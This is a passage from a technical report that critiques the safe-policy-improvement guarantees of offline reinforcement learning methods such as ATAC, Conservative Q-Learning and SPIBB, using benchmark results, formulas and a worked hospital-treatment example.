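| Pen rotation, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
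| Door opening, human demonstrations | 28.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Moving an object, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

ATAC beat the logged behavior on all 12 walking and running datasets. Neither ATAC nor any other method in the comparison beat it on any of the eight datasets that contain human demonstrations. This failure matters because the logging policy is unknown when humans make the decisions.

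Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human policy isn't among the candidates because people may remember earlier steps. But memory alone shouldn't cause the problem because, by the occupancy theorem of Laroche and colleagues, a memoryless policy can match a person with memory if the recorded state is complete. Perhaps the state omits something, or the networks can't represent the human policy. ATAC also requires its policies to keep some randomness, which could exclude very precise movements. Too few demonstrations could also explain the problem.

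On one hopper dataset, ATAC beat the logged behavior for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting at zero and raising $\beta$ until performance drops, without deploying a policy much worse than the old one. This works only if imitation performs well, because ATAC imitates the logged behavior at $\beta = 0$. On the door demonstrations, plain behavior cloning scores 0.5, while the human demonstrators scored 28.6, so even $\beta = 0$ could be a bad starting point.

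### The yardstick in Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change how the program learns its action values. Besides fitting the records, training lowers the values of actions the new policy prefers and raises those of logged actions. Writing $D$ for the records, it adds this term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\,a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

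The second average again needs only the logged actions. Kumar and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods such as SPIBB, which they consider limited by the accuracy of the estimate when the logging policy is unknown.

But the safe-improvement theorem does contain an estimate. Kumar and colleagues define $\hat\pi_b(a|s)$ as the recorded share of each action, the same count estimate that Simão and colleagues use, and prove that with high probability

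$$\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\hat\pi_b) - \zeta$$

$$\zeta = 2\left(\frac{C_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{max} C_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N(s)}\big(D_{CQL}(s)+1\big)}\right] - \big(\hat\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(\hat\pi_b)\big)$$

The constants $C_r$ and $C_T$ account for errors in the recorded rewards and transitions. The expectation is over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated MDP, and $D_{CQL}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)^2/\hat\pi_b(a|s) - 1$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the recorded shares. The surrounding text calls the result an improvement "over the behavior policy", which is more than the theorem proves.

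This comparison leaves out the difference $\rho(\hat\pi_b) - \rho(\pi_b)$, the error of the estimate. Take the earlier example in which the true values of A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and the doctors' policy is worth 0.61. If the only recorded patient in this state received D, then $\hat\pi_b$ always gives D. A policy that gives D to everyone performs exactly as well as $\hat\pi_b$, although it does 0.41 worse than the doctors.

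The missing piece is a bound on the clone's loss. Simão and colleagues' term has a suitable form, and Foster and colleagues' log-loss bound has a complete proof. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the two parts separate. It assumes one limit on the behavior cloning error and another on the error in estimating improvement over the clone, and bounds the cloning error in a separate theorem.

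One step in Kumar and colleagues' proof also looks incomplete, though this objection is this report's own. The factor of 2 in $\zeta$ is meant to cover the estimation errors of both policies. The proof compares these errors state by state, but the two policies can visit different states. If the new policy avoids rarely recorded states and $\hat\pi_b$ doesn't, the error for $\hat\pi_b$ can be larger.

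The theorem doesn't rely on the disputed claim that $\hat\pi_b$ could have generated the data, because it bounds the transition error separately for every recorded state-action pair. Those errors don't depend on which policy chose the action.

### Shares are not counts

ATAC and Conservative Q-Learning are closer than they look. For a single decision, a short calculation (again original) shows that if $f$ can take any value, ATAC maximizes

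$$\sum_a \pi(a)\hat R(a) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\hat\pi_b(a)} - 1\right)$$

up to a constant. Conservative Q-Learning maximizes the same expression with $\alpha$ in place of $1/(2\beta)$. Neither program fits a separate model of the doctors, but both behave as if they had the count estimate and penalized distance from it. The table applies this to the hospital example.

| Treatment | Count | SPIBB, estimated baseline | Decision Points RL | Penalty, α = 0.02 | Penalty, α = 0.5 |
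|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 8 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak penalty gives C to 60% of patients based on two records, and the strong one leaves nearly half on A. With a fixed $\alpha$, both results would be the same for 20,000 patients with the same shares and averages. The earlier KL penalty had the same weakness, so removing the clone from the algorithm doesn't fix it.

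Sharma and colleagues built a test problem around this weakness. One of its ten actions is optimal, another is mediocre but frequent, and the other eight lead to very low values. They argue that Conservative Q-Learning picks the mediocre action if its penalty is strong and may pick a bad one if the penalty is weak. In their runs, neither Conservative Q-Learning nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy.

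### Later methods

*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moves the penalty from actions to states, but its safe-improvement theorem still compares the new policy with $\hat\pi_b$, which the paper calls the "data-implied behaviour policy".

The 2026 work by Choi and colleagues on improving a policy in several small steps anchors the first step directly to the logged actions. It also includes an improvement result, for an objective $F$ that scores a policy's actions in the recorded states:

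$$F(\pi_K) \ge F(\pi_0) - 2\epsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\mathrm{dist}(\pi_{k-1},\pi_k)^2}{2h_k} - \xi_k\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the size of step $k$, $\xi_k$ is its optimization error, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated objective among the policies that training passes through. The logging policy's probabilities don't appear, but the guarantee depends on $\epsilon$, which Choi and colleagues assume rather than derive. They don't claim that it is small for a trained network.

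$F$ also differs from the performance $\rho$ because it averages over the states in the records, while the new policy may lead patients into other states. The result compares the new policy with the starting policy $\pi_0$, which for TD3+BC corresponds to the average recorded action. In the earlier dosing example, it would guarantee at best an improvement over giving everyone 5 mg.
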